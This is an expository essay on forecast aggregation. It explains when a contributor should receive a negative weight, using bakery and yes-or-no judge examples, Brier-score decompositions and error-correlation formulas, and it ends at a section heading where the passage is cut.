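# When Forecast Aggregation Should Assign Negative Weight to a Contributor

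## What a weight does, and four ways a contributor can be bad

Forecast aggregation merges several forecasts of the same thing into one. The contributors may be people, surveys, market prices or statistical models. The usual method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each contributor's forecast by a number, its weight, and adds up the results. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was remarkably close to the truth. In 1969 the economists Bates and Granger worked out which weights make the combined error as small as possible. Most people who combine forecasts keep every weight at zero or above. When they fit the weights to past results without this restriction, some come out negative, which moves the combined forecast away from those contributors' forecasts.

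Suppose a bakery owner averages her staff's forecasts each evening to decide how many loaves to bake, and one person's forecast has been wrong every day so far. She could drop that person from the average or treat their forecast as a hint to go the other way. The better choice depends on how the forecasts are wrong, which a record of daily misses doesn't show.

### Pools, scores and weights

The linear pool is a weighted sum of the forecasts themselves. If one contributor puts the probability of an event at 0.3 and another at 0.8, equal weights give 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55.

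The log-odds pool first converts each probability p into its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. For 0.3 and 0.8 the log-odds are −0.85 and 1.39. With a weight of one half each, they sum to 0.27, which converts back to a probability of 0.57. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, use the same two numbers to argue that the right rule depends on where the reports come from. They recommend averaging when the reports describe alternative cases, only one of which applies, and adding log-odds when each report rests on evidence about the same case. If that evidence is independent and both contributors started from 50%, each should get a weight of one, which raises the answer to 0.63.

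The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome across questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A contributor who gave 0.8 to something that happened and 0.3 to something that didn't scores (0.2² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.065. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

It also matters whether two contributors go wrong together. Error correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to +1. Suppose one contributor's errors on four questions are +2, −2, +1 and −1, and another's are +1, −1, +2 and −2. The products of the pairs sum to 8, the squares in either list sum to 10, and the correlation is 8/10 = 0.8. (The shortcut works because both lists average zero and have the same spread.)

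Real error correlations can be that high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to one oracle plus some noise. That seems a little strong to rest on this number alone, because on yes/no questions part of the correlation arises without any shared mistake about the world. For example, two contributors who answer 50% to everything have identical errors, and so a correlation of +1.

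Suppose A forecasts 40 and B forecasts 60, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The linear pool gives 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 55. When two weights sum to one, the result is B's forecast moved towards A's by a fraction of the gap equal to A's weight, so weights between zero and one give a result between the two forecasts. If A's weight is −0.5 and B's is 1.5, the result is −20 + 90 = 70, which lies beyond B on the side away from A. With any number of contributors, weights that sum to one can take the combination below the lowest forecast or above the highest only if at least one weight is negative.

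The log-odds pool follows the same rule, but people often use it with weights that sum to more than one. Two reports of 0.8, each with a weight of one, combine to 0.94, which is outside the range of the reports even though neither weight is negative. With negative weights, the linear pool can produce a value that isn't a valid probability. Weights of −0.5 on 0.3 and 1.5 on 0.9 give 1.2, whereas the log-odds pool gives 0.98 with the same weights.

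Each restriction on the weights rests on an assumption. In *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) note that weights summing to one keep the combination unbiased if every contributor is unbiased. Requiring non-negative weights assumes that every contributor adds something useful. Together, the two rules assume that the truth lies within the range of the forecasts, which is false whenever every forecast is too low.

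The weather-forecasting study *TaiJi* (2026) tested this by combining five machine-learning and physics-based forecasts. For every variable in its main results, unlimited weights did best, followed by weights from −1 to 1, then positive weights of any size, and finally weights from 0 to 1. This ranking may mean that the truth often lay outside the five forecasts, but the study cautions that similar forecasts can also produce large weights that offset one another.

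### Four people who are wrong every day

Suppose the bakery sells 50, 70 and 90 loaves over three days. Each of the staff below forecasts the wrong number on all three days.

The cashier is noisy:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Cashier's forecast | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Error | +10 | −20 | +10 |

The errors average zero and have no correlation with sales. The forecasts still contain some information, since the highest one came on the busiest day, but they work best when damped. Multiplying them by 0.57 and adding 30 cuts the sum of squared errors from 600 to about 343. The multiplier is the spread of sales divided by the spread of sales plus the spread of the noise, here 800/(800 + 600). More noise moves the multiplier closer to zero but never makes it negative, so this kind of noise alone is no reason to give a contributor negative weight.

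Noise may well be the most common of the four defects. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, analysed four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments to find out why training, teamwork and tracking talent improved forecasts. For all three, reduced noise accounted for the largest share of the improvement.

They illustrate the idea with coins. A forecaster has to give the probability that two tosses both come up heads. Someone tells her the results of two tosses, but only one of them is a toss she is forecasting. She assumes both are, so she answers 1 if both came up heads and 0 otherwise. Her forecasts have a variance of 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is covariance with the outcome and 0.125 is noise.

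The apprentice is biased:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Apprentice's forecast | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Error | −30 | −30 | −30 |

The apprentice has the worst possible record by number of large misses, three out of three, but adding 30 to each forecast makes them all correct. Changing their sign would ruin them, because all the apprentice's information is in the rise from day to day. Flipping the forecasts around their average of 40 gives 60, 40 and 20. Adding 30 then gives 90, 70 and 50, so the owner would bake the most on the quietest day.

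Fitting the weights by regression on past results, with a constant term, finds the 30 automatically. Granger and Ramanathan proposed this method in 1984 and, according to Wang and colleagues, considered it better than the 1969 weights whether or not the contributors are biased.

Probability forecasts can have the same defect. All three models in Spiro's study leaned towards "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. The natural remedy is to shift their forecasts down, ideally on the log-odds scale so that none drops below zero. A shift doesn't change the order of the forecasts. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses this fact in a robustness test that corrupted the human forecasts used to train a correction model, in one version by adding a constant to all of them. The trained model remained fairly good at ranking events that happened above events that didn't.

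The assistant is redundant. Each evening he looks at the head baker's number and changes it on a whim:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Head baker's forecast | 55 | 75 | 80 |
| Assistant's forecast | 65 | 65 | 80 |

The head baker's squared errors sum to 150. Averaging the two forecasts raises the sum to 200, and so does giving the assistant a weight of −0.5. The best weight for him is exactly zero. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) gives the general result that a forecast equal to another forecast plus unrelated noise should get zero weight. The assistant's forecast is redundant only when the head baker's is available, so it is still useful on a day when the head baker is ill.

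The delivery driver is anti-predictive. He judges by the wholesale orders in his van, and at this bakery those happen to be large when few people come into the shop:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Driver's forecast | 95 | 75 | 55 |
| Error | +45 | +5 | −35 |

Adding a constant can't correct these forecasts, since even the best one, −5, leaves errors of +40 and −40. But subtracting each forecast from 145 gives the correct sales for all three days. The driver's forecasts are as informative about sales as the apprentice's, but the owner has to give them a negative weight.

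Reversal is the right correction for only one of the four, the contributor whose readings fall as the truth rises. The model of Satopää and colleagues cannot represent him, because its information term runs from zero, for a forecaster who knows nothing, to one, for a forecaster who knows everything.

### Calibration and resolution

For probabilities, the Brier score can be split into parts that separate the driver's kind of badness from ignorance. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this split to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973. Calibration, also called reliability, measures how closely stated probabilities match frequencies, such as whether events a contributor gave an 80% chance happened 80% of the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases that happen from cases that don't, regardless of the probabilities stated. The Brier score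 equals the uncertainty of the events, minus resolution, plus calibration error.

Consider 100 events, half of which happen. The uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and four contributors compare like this:

| Contributor | Forecasts, and how often the event then happened | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80% (happened 80%), 20% (happened 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
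| Always 50% | 50% (happened 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always 90% | 90% (happened 50%) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Reversed | 20% (happened 80%), 80% (happened 20%) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

The contributor who always says 50% has perfect calibration but is useless. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that good calibration is easy to achieve if the forecasts needn't contain any information. The reversed contributor has by far the worst score but exactly as much resolution as the skilled one. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) point out that, in the extreme, a forecaster who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't has the highest possible resolution and a calibration error of 1.

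This matters when deciding whether to ignore a contributor or bet against them. Zhu and Ebert, in a guide to forecast verification, explain that statistical correction can repair calibration but can't add resolution. Reversal is one such correction. A weight of −1 in a log-odds pool turns 20% into 80% and 80% into 20%, which lowers the reversed contributor's score from 0.52 to 0.16. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* interprets the two terms in the same way. Calibration error is how much the best relabelling of the forecasts would improve the contributor's score (0.52 − 0.16 = 0.36). Resolution is how much better the relabelled forecasts score than the base rate (0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09). No relabelling, including reversal, can make the contributor who always says 90% beat the base rate.

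If every forecast in a real record is a different number, each one forms its own group and the formula gives any contributor maximal resolution, so the forecasts must first be sorted into bins. A popular alternative to binning fits the best relabelling that never falls as the forecast rises. Prati and Johari describe this method and state its assumption that higher forecasts mean higher chances. For the reversed contributor, the best such curve is flat and the resolution comes out as zero, the same as for an ignorant contributor.

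*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) splits the Brier score differently, in a way that shows whether forecasts move with or against outcomes. Its three terms are the mismatch between the spread of forecasts and the spread of outcomes, a penalty for any correlation below +1, and the squared average bias. The skilled and the reversed contributor have the same mismatch (0.04) and no bias, but their correlations with outcomes are +0.6 and −0.6, so the correlation penalty is 0.12 for the skilled contributor and 0.48 for the reversed one.

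### What the sign of a weight can't tell you

So far each contributor has been corrected separately, but in a pool each contributor's weight also depends on the other forecasts. Suppose the apprentice, who forecasts 20, 40 and 60, is pooled with a colleague who forecasts 35, 55 and 75, and the weights must sum to one with no constant term. Both are always too low, the apprentice by 30 and the colleague by 15. A weight of −1 for the apprentice and 2 for the colleague gives 50, 70 and 90, which match the outcomes exactly. This works because the gap between the two forecasts equals the colleague's error, so adding the gap to the colleague's forecast corrects it. Radchenko and colleagues find the same effect more generally when a pool contains forecasts with strongly correlated errors.

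If the colleague is replaced by someone who is always 30 too high, the best weight for the apprentice becomes +0.5. The apprentice's forecasts are the same as before, and they never fell when sales rose. A negative weight in a combination therefore doesn't show, by itself, that the contributor is anti-predictive. To find that out, the owner has to check whether the apprentice's own forecasts and sales move in opposite directions.

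## Contributors who are reliably wrong

The right weight for the bakery's apprentice depended on who else was in the pool, because the forecasters' errors were related. When errors are unrelated, each contributor's weight depends only on their own record, and a negative weight means that the contributor is wrong more often than right. Judges who answer yes or no are the simplest case.

### The weight of a yes-or-no judge

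Suppose a judge is right with probability p, whether the true answer is yes or no. A "yes" from this judge is p/(1−p) times as likely when the answer is yes as when it's no, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of yes by that ratio. In log-odds, a "yes" adds ln(p/(1−p)) and a "no" subtracts the same amount. If the judges err independently, these amounts add, so ln(p/(1−p)) is the judge's weight. It is 1.39 for a judge who is right 80% of the time, 0.41 at 60%, zero at 50%, −0.41 at 40% and −0.85 at 30%.

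Suppose Ada is right 80% of the time, Ben 60% and Carl 30%, and yes and no start out equally likely. Ada says no, while Ben and Carl say yes. The log-odds of yes are −1.39 + 0.41 − 0.85 = −1.83, which is a probability of 0.14, although a majority vote would favor yes two to one. Without Carl the probability would be 0.27, so his "yes" roughly halves it. Calculating directly from the probabilities of the reports gives the same answer. These three reports have probability 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.036 if the answer is yes and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.224 if it's no, and 0.036/(0.036 + 0.224) = 0.14. If yes had a prior probability of 80%, the prior's log-odds of 1.39 would be added to the sum without changing the weights, and the result would be 0.39.

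Nitzan and Paroush published the log-odds rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman derived it independently in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), then learned that people working on pattern recognition already knew the mathematics. They consider a group of two people who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than letting one of the better two decide alone. Log-odds weights raise the group's accuracy to 92.7%, because the weaker three then matter only when the stronger two disagree.

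Shapley and Grofman pay little attention to voters who are right less than half the time, but they restate Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which covers such voters. If independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters and 71% with seven. If they are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time with three voters, 29% with seven, and only about 2% with 101, so doing the opposite of what the 101 voters chose would be right about 98% of the time.

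### Boosting and crowd workers

The judge's weight also appears, halved, in AdaBoost, a machine-learning method that Freund and Schapire introduced in the 1990s. Halving every weight doesn't change who wins a vote. AdaBoost builds a classifier by combining the votes of many crude rules, each with the weight ½ ln((1−ε)/ε), where ε is the rule's error rate on the training examples. A rule that is wrong 70% of the time gets −0.42, so its votes count the other way. Freund and Schapire pointed out that reversing votes works only with two classes. With more, knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't tell you which of the others is right.

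When AdaBoost measures ε, it counts examples more heavily if earlier rules got them wrong, so a rule can get a negative weight despite being right about most of the original examples. A rule's weight therefore depends on the rest of the pool, unlike under independence.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene addressed a harder problem, in which several doctors had recorded different answers about the same patients and nobody knew the truth. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's, and uses it to estimate each doctor's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. People now use the method on crowd workers, who label images or text for small payments. A worker who consistently swaps the two labels ends up with a negative weight. But the records would look identical if every true answer and every worker's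 accuracy were reversed, so the method has to assume that workers are mostly better than chance. Forecasting has an advantage because events eventually show who was right.

Raykar and Yu (2012) used a model of this kind to find workers who label at random. They describe each worker by two numbers, the share of true yeses they label yes (sensitivity) and the share of true noes they label no (specificity). When the two sum to one, the labels carry no information. A sum below one means the worker flips labels, on purpose or by accident, and flipping them back recovers the information. The worker's weight is the log-odds of the sensitivity plus the log-odds of the specificity.

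A hit rate can mislead when yes and no aren't equally common. Suppose 90% of events happen, and a cautious contributor predicts "yes" for 40% of those that happen and 10% of those that don't. The contributor is right 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 45% of the time, worse than a coin. But a "yes" from this person quadruples the odds that the event will happen, and the right weight is −0.41 + 2.20 = 1.79, so reversing this contributor's predictions because of the 45% hit rate would be a serious mistake.

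### Why reliable error should be rare

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argued in a 2007 blog post that people who are wrong nearly all the time should hardly exist. *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a page about the post on the forum LessWrong, explains that there are a million ways to get something wrong, and that bad reasoning doesn't produce "antitrue" conclusions that one can negate. The argument rests on an idea from his essay *What is Evidence?*, that beliefs are evidence only if they are entangled with reality, meaning that they would have been different if the facts had been different. Someone who is wrong on 99% of yes-or-no questions has beliefs that are very entangled with reality. To be wrong that often on their own, they would have to do all the work of an expert who is right 99% of the time and then draw the opposite conclusion.

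With an even prior, an answer from someone with accuracy p provides 1 + p log₂ p + (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits of information. This is 0.92 bits at an accuracy of 99% or 1%, 0.12 at 70% or 30%, 0.03 at 60% or 40%, and zero at 50%. Someone who knows nothing would be right about 50% of the time, so a record far below that needs another explanation.

Piovarchy (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, asks whether you should doubt a belief because disreputable people share it. He mostly thinks not, arguing that people confuse the unreliable, whose answers have little correlation with the truth, with the anti-reliable, whose answers are negatively correlated with it. Someone who knows nothing scores near 0% when asked to name the president, but about 50% on a true/false quiz. The confusion arises partly because we usually see people fail open-ended questions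 like the first, and we imagine they would be just as wrong on a true/false quiz.

Even a contributor who really is reliably wrong provides less information when a question has more options. Someone who always calls a coin wrongly is as informative as someone who always calls it correctly. With a six-sided die, an always-wrong call rules out only one face and provides 0.26 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for an always-right call. For questions with k equally likely options, a contributor who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1−p)) + ln(k−1). This is zero at p = 1/k, the accuracy of random guessing, so a contributor who is wrong about a die five times out of six gets no weight.

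Piovarchy also doubts that anyone could be wrong on every question, because their answers would have to change with the wording of the question. He imagines people who believe that refugees commit more crime than others, when in fact they commit somewhat less. These people would wrongly say yes if asked whether refugees commit more crime, but rightly say no if asked whether refugees commit the same amount. A listener who reversed both answers would conclude that the rates are equal, which is also false.

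A constant bias can also make a forecaster look reliably backwards on yes-or-no questions about thresholds. The apprentice always forecasts 30 loaves too few. If asked whether sales will pass 35 on the first day, 55 on the second and 75 on the third, he says no and is wrong every time. If each threshold were 25 loaves lower, he would say yes and be right every time. Adding 30 to his forecasts corrects the first set of answers and leaves the second unchanged, whereas reversing his answers corrects the first set but makes the second wrong. It's therefore worth asking for a contributor's numerical forecast before concluding that their yes-or-no answers should be reversed.

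Scott Alexander thought Yudkowsky's version a bit too strong, and his reply, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, describes how bad advocates can lower the probability of a claim. In his example, two respected archaeologists, both Mormon, publish on the same day. One says that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, the other that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. The Zulu claim deserves more attention, he argues, because Mormon belief gives people a reason to make the Israelite claim whether or not it's true. If you then learned that many Mormons believed the Zulu claim for religious reasons too, its probability would drop back towards where it stood before anyone published, but not below. In a pool, this is a reason to cut a contributor's weight to zero, but not to make it negative.

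Philosophers use the word "anti-expert" for someone whose beliefs on a subject tend to be false. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) hold that learning that one of your own faculties is unreliable calls for a very different response from learning that it is anti-reliable. A walker with an unreliable sense of direction should ignore it, while one whose sense of direction usually points backwards should go the opposite way.

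That works for a hunch, but not for the walker's final opinion. If he concludes that the village is to the north, but also thinks his conclusions about villages are false, he ought to change his mind, and then the new conclusion is suspect too. Egan and Elga prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably think they are. The Brier score gives a simple example of such a limit. Someone who gives an event probability q expects a score of q(1−q), which is never above 0.25. So a coherent forecaster can't expect to do worse than a person who always says 50%, even if their actual score is 0.52, like that of the reversed contributor described earlier.

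In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) disagrees with Egan and Elga's thesis that it is never rational to believe oneself an anti-expert, and describes cases where the belief makes real people more rational. I don't think an aggregator needs to settle this disagreement, because the aggregator can reverse a contributor's forecasts without holding the contributor's beliefs.

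### Where it happens anyway

The easiest case to explain is a contributor who misreads the response scale. Suppose a survey asks people to rate the chance of a recession from 1 for very likely to 5 for very unlikely, and some respondents read the scale the other way round. They know as much as anyone else, but their answers are reversed. A few check questions with obvious answers will usually catch the mistake, since someone guessing at random would get five yes-or-no questions all wrong only about 3% of the time. Recoding the answers corrects the error, and for a yes-or-no judge this is equivalent to flipping the sign of the weight.

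A whole population can score below chance on questions that fool people. *Factfulness* (Rosling et al., 2018) reports a survey of nearly 12,000 people in 14 countries about world trends such as poverty and vaccination. Each question had three options, so guessing would get about four of twelve right, but people averaged about two. Their outdated, gloomy view of the world steered them away from the right option. If a respondent's answer has a one-in-six chance of being right, each of the other two options has, on average, a 5/12 chance.

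Rosling's findings are hard to apply to forecasts because he knew the answers and picked subjects on which people's views were out of date. Nobody can select questions about the future by whether people will get them wrong. Critics can select forecasts afterwards, by listing a pundit's famous misses, but any pundit's record would look anti-predictive if compiled that way.

The exception is deception, where someone does the expert's work and then reverses the result. One commenter on Alexander's post gives the example of a pathological liar, whose claims are evidence against themselves. The liar has to know the truth or have access to someone who does. Piovarchy makes a similar point with a university security guard who goes to scientists' talks, thinks the scientists are part of a conspiracy, and believes the opposite of whatever they say. You could learn some science by reversing the guard's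 beliefs, but the information comes from the scientists, and you can rarely reach the guard without being able to reach them.

Shapley and Grofman describe a case in which an opponent has deceived one of three voters, who is now certain to be wrong, and nobody knows which one. The other two are each right with probability r, independently. The three can agree only when they are all wrong, so the best rule is to follow a two-to-one majority and oppose a unanimous vote. With r = 0.8, this rule is right 68% of the time, compared with 64% for always following the majority. No set of weights on the three voters, positive or negative, can reproduce it. With r = 0.6, the majority is right only 36% of the time, and Shapley and Grofman remark that deciding by chance would be better. Voting against the majority would be right 64% of the time.

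Finally, a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a traffic service forecasts tomorrow's delay on a motorway. If it forecasts 40 minutes, drivers stay away and the delay is 10, but if it forecasts 10, they all come and the delay is 40. The service is perfectly anti-predictive, and would be even if it picked its numbers at random, because the forecast causes the outcome. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't cover this case, since the service's forecasts can be correlated with the delay without the service knowing anything. Reversing the forecast works for a while, but if drivers start following the reversed forecast instead, it fails in the same way. In this example the delay is always 50 minus the forecast, so a forecast of 25 would come true. Grunberg and Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, a forecast exists that remains correct after people have reacted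 to it.

### How many questions it takes

An aggregator who suspects one of these mechanisms still has to check the record. The number of independent questions needed to tell a true accuracy of p from 50%, with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is approximately

[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1−p))) / (0.5 − p)]²

| True accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20 |
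| 30% | 47 |
| 40% | 194 |
| 45% | 783 |

A good forecaster whose scale is backwards will therefore show up quickly. Detecting a contributor who is only slightly worse than chance takes hundreds of questions, which few contributors ever answer. Market gurus, whose hit rates average close to 50%, are in the part of the table that requires the most questions. These counts apply only if the questions are independent. If they come in batches of ten about the same election or company, and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, the requirement of 194 questions rises to about 540.

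The more contributors an aggregator checks, the more likely it is that some will look reliably wrong by chance. Suppose 100 people each flip a coin to answer 50 yes-or-no questions. About 10 of them will score 40% or lower, and the worst will probably score around 32%. Reversing those 10 people's answers would give excellent results on the old questions but about 50% on new ones. To keep the chance of wrongly flagging any of the 100 below 5%, the aggregator would need a cut-off of about 13 right answers out of 50, or 26%.

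The argument that reliable error is rare supports a low prior probability that any given contributor is reliably wrong. Suppose 2 of the 100 contributors are right only 40% of the time and the other 98 guess by coin flip. A score of 40% or lower would flag about one of the two and about ten of the 98, so roughly nine in ten of the people flagged would be guessing.

Or suppose that contributors of this type are usually right about 60% of the time, and the aggregator is as sure of this as if a new contributor had already got 60 out of 100 right. After 20 right out of 50, the estimate is 80 out of 150, or 53%. The weight goes from 0.41 down to 0.13 and stays positive. It seems to me that most contributors with bad records should end up about there, with a small weight and not a reversed one. (A confirmed coding error is different, since the evidence for it doesn't come only from the score.)

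### When the contributor can respond

We have assumed so far that the contributor keeps making the same mistakes regardless of how the aggregator uses their forecasts. That is a safe assumption for an old survey, but much less safe for a person who wants to influence the result.

Suppose an adviser knows whether the answer is yes or no and wants the listener to get it wrong. The adviser tells the truth with probability t, and the listener follows the advice with probability f and otherwise does the opposite. The listener is right with probability ½ + 2(t − ½)(f − ½). If the adviser mostly lies, the listener should reverse the advice, but then the adviser does better by telling the truth, and the listener should go back to following. This cycle stops only when the adviser's reports carry no information about the truth and the listener has no reason to follow or reverse them, which leaves the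 adviser with a weight of zero.

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models repeated advice to a listener who doesn't know whether the adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth for a long time while little is at stake, to build up trust, and then lie when it matters most. In Sobel's model the adviser knows the facts exactly, so one lie gives the enemy away. Benabou and Laroque (1992) gave the adviser imperfect information, to reflect the position of financial insiders and gurus. An honest adviser is then sometimes wrong too, so the public can't be sure whether a wrong forecast was a lie. Trust therefore falls only gradually, and the manipulation can go on for much longer.

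An enemy can exploit negative weights by reversing the same trick. If the enemy knows that the pool fits its weights to past results, they can deliberately answer 30 unimportant questions wrongly. After adding one right and one wrong answer as a mild correction for the short record, the pool estimates the enemy's accuracy at 1/32 and assigns a weight of −3.43. When the important question arrives, the enemy truthfully says yes, and the pool, if it has no other information, gives yes a probability of 3%.

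Positive weights can also be manipulated, as Sobel's model shows, but an honest contributor who learns that their weight is positive has no reason to change anything. An honest contributor who learns that the pool reverses their forecasts may start saying the opposite of what they think, or may find the mistake and correct it. Suppose Carl, who was right 30% of the time, discovers that he had been reading the scale backwards and is now right 70% of the time. If the pool keeps his old weight of −0.85, it now reverses the forecasts of a contributor who is right more often than Ben.

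## Good forecasters whose errors overlap with a better one's

Ada, Ben and Carl made independent errors, but people who forecast the same thing rarely do. Wang and colleagues point out that forecasts usually rest on overlapping information and similar methods, so they seldom fall on opposite sides of the truth. This overlap is probably the most common reason a negative weight is correct, and a forecaster given one can be honest, unbiased and fairly accurate.

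### The weight for two forecasts

Suppose Dana and Eli forecast the same quantity every month. Neither is biased, and Dana is the more accurate. Let d be the standard deviation of Dana's errors (the square root of their variance), e the standard deviation of Eli's, and ρ the correlation between the two sets of errors. If Eli gets weight w and Dana gets 1 − w, the combined error is w times Eli's error plus 1 − w times Dana's. Its variance is

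V = w²e² + (1 − w)²d² + 2w(1 − w)ρde

The best weight is at the bottom of this curve, where its slope is zero:

2we² − 2(1 − w)d² + 2(1 − 2w)ρde = 0

Solving for w gives

w = (d² − ρde) / (d² + e² − 2ρde)

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, which is positive unless the gap never changes. The sign of w therefore depends on the numerator. Eli's weight is negative exactly when ρde > d², that is, when the error correlation ρ exceeds d/e, the ratio of Dana's standard deviation to Eli's. Since no correlation exceeds 1, only the less accurate forecaster can get a negative weight. If they are equally accurate, each gets a weight of one half, whatever the correlation.

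Bates and Granger derived this weight in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969) and used it to combine two sets of forecasts of airline passenger traffic. Liu and Vasnev (2026) reprint the monthly errors for 1953 in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*. The two forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their simple average had a mean squared error of 150. The errors had a correlation of about 0.55 and their standard deviations were within 3% of each other, so the best weights were both close to one half. Because the standard deviations were so similar, the correlation would have had to exceed 0.97 for either weight to be negative.

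Suppose Dana's errors have a standard deviation of 1, Eli's have a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.8. The correlation is greater than the ratio of the standard deviations, 0.5, so Eli's weight is negative. It equals (1 − 1.6)/(1 + 4 − 3.2) = −1/3, and Dana's is 4/3. The combined error has a variance of 0.8, compared with 1.0 for Dana alone and 2.05 for the simple average. The table keeps the same standard deviations and changes only the correlation.

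| Error correlation | Eli's weight | Dana's weight | Variance with best weights | Variance of simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 0.33 | 2.20 |

Eli is exactly as useful when his errors have a correlation of 0.8 with Dana's as when the correlation is zero, and at 0.5 he adds nothing to her forecast. So if weights can be negative, an Eli with a correlation of 0.8 is a better partner for Dana than one with 0.5. The university lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* give the common advice to prefer the contributor with the smaller positive covariance (the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations) when two candidates are equally accurate. That advice is sound if weights can't go below zero.

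The best combination is never worse than Dana alone, because a weight of zero on Eli is always an option. Dickinson (1975), in *Some Comments on the Combination of Forecasts*, proved this for any number of forecasts and explained how negative weights arise.

### What the gap between the forecasts reveals

Suppose Dana forecasts 10 and Eli forecasts 13. With the weights above, the combination is 4/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 13 = 9, which is lower than both forecasts.

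Eli's weight is negative because of how his errors relate to Dana's. When Dana is too high by 1, Eli is too high by ρe/d = 1.6 on average. So if Eli is above Dana, the most likely explanation is that both are too high, and Eli more so. The covariance between Dana's error and the gap is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, and the variance of the gap is 1.8, so on average Dana's error is 0.6/1.8, or a third, of the gap. Here the gap is 3, which suggests that Dana is 1 too high.

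Radchenko and colleagues describe the same thing geometrically. Reflecting Eli's 13 across Dana's 10 gives 7, and any weight for Eli between −1 and 0 puts the combination between 7 and 10.

The correction is right on average but often wrong in a given month. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the truth lies beyond Dana's forecast, on the side away from Eli, about 65% of the time. It lies between the two forecasts about 20% of the time and beyond Eli's about 15% of the time.

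One plausible reason a forecaster might exaggerate another's errors is that both overreact to the same news, by different amounts. Liu and Vasnev cite work by Bordalo and colleagues which found that individual economic forecasters typically overreact. Suppose the bakery usually sells 70 loaves, and a sunny weather report suggests 20 more. Such reports are unreliable, so the best response is to go half the way, to 80. Dana goes 60% of the way and says 82, while Eli believes the whole report and says 90. Weights of 1.25 on Dana and −0.25 on Eli give 80, and the same weights work for every weather report, since Eli always overshoots by five times as much as Dana. If Dana instead underreacted, moving only 40% of the way, Eli's weight would be positive, at 1/6.

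If the correlation is 1, Eli's errors are always exactly twice Dana's. The weights are then −1 for Eli and 2 for Dana, and the combination has no error. The bakery example has the same pattern, with the apprentice 30 loaves too low every day and the colleague 15 too low.

A high correlation alone doesn't justify a negative weight, though. The bakery's assistant, who copied the head baker and added noise, deserved a weight of zero. If Dana's errors have a variance of 1 and Eli copies her forecasts with added noise of variance 3, the standard deviation of his errors is again 2. But the covariance of their errors is now Dana's variance, 1, so the numerator of his weight is 1 − 1 = 0. The gap between their forecasts is only Eli's noise, which contains no information about Dana's error. The weight is still zero when the noise is small enough for the correlation to be 0.99.

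The sign of Eli's weight depends on how much his error rises on average when Dana's rises by 1. His weight is positive if the rise is less than 1, zero if it is exactly 1, and negative if it is more than 1, meaning that his errors exaggerate Dana's.

A contributor can become more useful by becoming less accurate. If the correlation stays at 0.8 while Eli's standard deviation grows from 2 to 10, his weight shrinks to −0.08, but the combined variance falls from 0.8 to 0.42. Eli's forecast is now mostly error, and because that error is strongly correlated with Dana's, his forecast helps estimate hers.

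### More than two forecasts

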